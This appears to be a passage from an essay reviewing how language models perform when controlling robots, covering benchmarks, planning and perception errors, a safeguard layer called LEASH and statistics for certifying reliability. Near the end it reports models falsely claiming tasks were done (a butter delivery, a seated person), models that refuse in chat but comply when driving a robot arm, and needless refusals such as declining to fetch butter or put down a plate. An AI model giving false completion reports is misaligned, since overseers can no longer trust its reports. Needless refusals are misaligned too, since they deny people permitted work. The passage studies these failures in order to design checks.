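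These models are more than a year old, and planning has improved a lot since then, as Anthropic's trials with a robot dog show. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without human help. The model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had completed, which included connecting to the dog's camera and laser scanner. The faster team had taken 181 minutes.

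Opus 4.7 still could not get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with poor control. People using a hand controller succeeded by watching where the ball went and correcting their next push. The tasks the model did quickly were mainly programming tasks, and success at them is weak evidence that it can push a ball where it needs to go.

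Berman and colleagues compared several ways of connecting models to robots, which helps locate the remaining errors. To test planning without perception, they gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for a complete list of movements in advance. The models improved after a few practice runs, but on a longer course, neither Opus 4.7 nor the stronger Claude Mythos Preview succeeded once, even after 20.

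To test perception, the researchers added information to the models' visual input. Depth maps made little difference to work with the arm. But when models could mark a point on the gripper's camera image and get the identity and distance of the object there, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Many of its earlier failures therefore came from locating objects imprecisely.

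Perceptual mistakes can be dangerous even when a model is otherwise doing what it should. In a test with a real robot dog, Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a blue X. It mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and headed for the door, and the researchers had to stop the dog.

Later models are better at choosing actions, but *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors persist. The study tested ten models on 1,000 cases. In one household simulation, several models had to clean a bar of soap and put it in a bathtub's basin. DeepSeek's model cleaned the soap but placed it on the bathtub instead of in the basin, which is a planning error. In another test, the same model brought a gripper to within 2.8 mm of the intended position above a ball, but four later checks indicated that it was not holding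 the ball.

Planning can also fail because a model does not account for safety. Zhu and colleagues tested six leading models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm, though not every model on both. Some tasks began with a dangerous request, such as putting a phone in water. Others began with a harmless request that would be dangerous to carry out in the obvious way. In the rest, something changed midway, such as a hand entering the basket where the robot was about to put a knife. They counted potential as well as actual harm, so carrying a drink over an electrical device counted even if nothing spilled.

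The tests also included a set of safeguards called LEASH, which gives the main model 13 safety rules and uses a second, faster model to review the request, each action, and each release or pour against the current camera pictures. The table shows how often each model caused harm.

| Model | Simulated arm | Simulated arm with safeguards | Real arm | Real arm with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
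| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip, although it could surely have explained why that was a bad idea. This is another case of a model not using information it has. The models did poorly on tasks that required a safer route, and the researchers conclude that models rarely plan for safety unless someone gives them explicit rules. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 failed partly because of poor control. Both struck the table in physical tests, which rules about hazards such as hot pans would not have prevented.

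### Language models or world models

Browning and LeCun's argument about text has become a dispute about how to build robots. LeCun and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li think text and language models are not enough for physical action. They want machines to have world models, which predict how a scene will change and how an action will affect it. Others use a language model to control the robot.

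*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model, talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a separate model turns camera images and instructions into movements. Together, they enable a humanoid robot to walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf.

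The planning model has to detect when a step is finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it found the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much worse at judging how far a task had progressed. It chose the right level out of five, from 0–20% to 80–100%, 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

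On the other side, LeCun can point to V-JEPA 2, a model he helped develop that learned to pick up and place objects mainly from video. Developers have also built world action models, which predict both future camera images and a robot's movements. One of them, Dream-1, can control two-armed robots it has never controlled before.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with 40 policies trained specifically for robots, using RoboDojo, a collection of 42 tasks for simulated robot arms. Astra chose every target position itself, and simple software converted these positions into joint movements. The table gives success rates for Astra, DM0.5 (the best of the trained policies) and OpenWAM-α (a world action model).

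| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 25.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 11.9% |

Astra had the highest average of any system, but its advantage came entirely from the generalisation and open-ended tasks. It arranged the answer to an equation in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy ever succeeded. It built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and sometimes knocked the tower down while reaching for the next block. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because only Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

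This result partly supports both sides. Astra, a general-purpose language model, ranked above specialised robot policies on the leaderboard, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are the wrong foundation for a robot. But Astra received pictures from three cameras at every step, so its success does not show that text is enough, and it was weak at precision and in moving scenes, as LeCun and Li would expect. OpenWAM-α is only one world action model, so its low average is weak evidence against the whole approach.

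Language models are also slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers at NVIDIA found that Astra did much better than the robot policy π0.5 on another set of tasks but took about 285 times as long per decision. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On a real robot, it cannot easily make up for mistakes by taking more steps, because some mistakes, such as breaking a cup, cannot be undone. Its observations may also be out of date by the time it acts, which matters when things change within seconds, as when milk is coming to the boil.

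Combining the two kinds of system helps in some cases. The robotics company Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, using about half as many tokens as Astra alone. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a trained arm policy, every model made the policy perform worse on familiar tasks by overriding good movements. The strongest models did achieve some successes on three new tasks that the policy could not do at all.

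### Certifying reliability without settling understanding

It seems possible to establish that a system is reliable without deciding whether it understands anything. The owner of a fruit-sorting machine, for example, can judge its reliability by counting its mistakes.

The statistics for this are simple. If a system fails with probability p, and its trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is therefore

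p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, but its true rate of harm in such tasks could still be as high as about 1.1%. It also caused none in 13 runs on the real arm, where the rate could be as high as 21%. These limits are optimistic because the simulated runs were not independent. They repeated 92 tasks three times each, and many tasks differed only in the objects used.

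To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, the robot would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. These simulated runs took about four minutes on average, so the testing would take 87 days of continuous running and cost around $24,000. A company that wants a robot to do one job can afford this.

Testing alone can certify that a robot is reliable, provided that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use it. A factory can ensure this by putting the robot in a cage with one kind of pan and one kind of stove. Searle and his critics could then agree that the robot is reliable while disagreeing about whether it understands what it is doing. In a home, nobody can list the situations in advance, so evidence of operational understanding becomes part of the reason to expect the robot to succeed. Researchers can test for operational understanding with new questions and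 changed conditions, so they still do not need to answer Searle.

Developers do not yet offer such a certificate for homes. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping function of its robot models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. That includes any work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would seem to cover handling a hot pan.

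### Fluent answers and physical competence

People who can explain clearly how to carry a hot pan can usually carry one. Anyone who judges a language model this way will probably overestimate what it can do, because its descriptions and its movements can come from very different abilities.

The results of Huang and colleagues show how poorly good answers predict successful action.

| Model | Spatial questions | Planning tasks | Tasks with a robot arm or gripper |
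|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 80% | 42% |
| Qwen-Max | 69% | 37% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 72% | 70% | 44% |

These models answered spatial questions almost equally well, but Qwen-Max completed less than half as many planning tasks as Astra and less than a quarter as many robot tasks.

Models also give confident reports that are wrong. Two models tested by Huang and colleagues had to sit a simulated person on a couch. Each issued the command to sit, reported that the person was seated and stopped, although the simulator showed the task was incomplete. In Butter-Bench, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. In a test by Berman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 confidently stated that a rubbish bin was out of the robot dog's way. The dog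 walked into the bin, caught its leg and dragged the bin a couple of metres.

Even a model that answers safety questions carefully may not act safely. *Refuses in chat, complies with arms*, a 2026 study cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that a model that refuses requests in chat does not keep refusing them when it controls a robot. A buyer who tested such a model by talking to it would overestimate its safety.

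This is strong evidence that a model's descriptions are an unreliable guide to its physical competence. It is only indirect evidence that the descriptions mislead people, because none of these trials measured what observers believed. To test that directly, researchers would show people a model's written plan for moving the pan, ask how likely it was to succeed, and compare their estimates with its actual success rate. Until they have done this for robots, it seems sensible to assume that people will trust such plans more than they should.

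### Matching checks to failures

Detour tests are a good way to find planning errors. After the robot has started moving the pan, a tester can block the route or put a laptop between the stove and the worktop. A robot with a usable model of the kitchen should find another way, whereas one that has only learned a sequence of movements will stop or carry the pan over the laptop. Berman and colleagues gave the robot dog such a test, in which invisible walls blocked the direct path to a goal. Opus 4.6 scored 15%, and Opus 4.7 scored only 3%, although the newer model had improved on other tasks. Developers therefore need to repeat the test for each new version.

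A robot may also act on the wrong source of information. One policy, for example, ignored its instruction and did the usual task for the scene. Testers can detect this by giving the robot conflicting cues, such as asking for the pan it does not usually move, or telling it that the hob is off when its sensor reads 200 °C. *Geometric Parrots* finds that models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they keep to a correct answer when challenged. A useful test must therefore count both how often a challenge corrects a mistake and how often it makes a model give up a correct answer.

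Asking a model to check its own answer is a poor substitute. When Huang and colleagues asked the small model Qwen-27B to review its answers to 18 spatial questions, it corrected one mistake and changed two right answers to wrong ones. A sensor should check facts about the present. A thermometer can show that the handle is cool, a force sensor that the gripper is holding the pan, and a scale that the pan is on the worktop. These readings do not depend on the model's description of what it has done and would have exposed the missed ball at once.

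Limits on an arm's force and speed suit errors of control because they reduce the damage when it hits a table or a person, whatever caused the movement. The limits should be in the controller, where the model cannot override them. *ARC* (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind test, every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30% of its constraints when it had to consider the limits of a robot's body, physics and images together. However, force limits do not prevent bad decisions, such as gently lowering a phone into a bowl of water.

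When none of these checks settles the matter, the robot should refuse or ask for help. Suppose that moving the pan has a benefit B, that an accident would have a cost H, and that the robot's estimated chance of moving the pan safely is p. The attempt is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (B + H)

If a burn is 99 times as bad as a cleared stove is good, the robot should act only when p, its estimated chance of success, is above 0.99. This works only if the robot's estimates are calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 attempts given a 99% chance of success do succeed. The safety scores in LEASH are not meant to be read as calibrated probabilities. The system allows an ordinary action if its score is above 0.5, but it allows a release or a pour, either of which can be irreversible, if the score is above 0.3.

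A test of refusal also has to count unnecessary refusals. In Butter-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained what the robot could do. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks involving people but were much more cautious on the real arm. On that arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all failed both to move a cleaver safely around a bystander and to pass someone a small knife. Dream-1 caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded in only 28% of them, and it would not even put down a plate for someone who had mentioned a peanut allergy.
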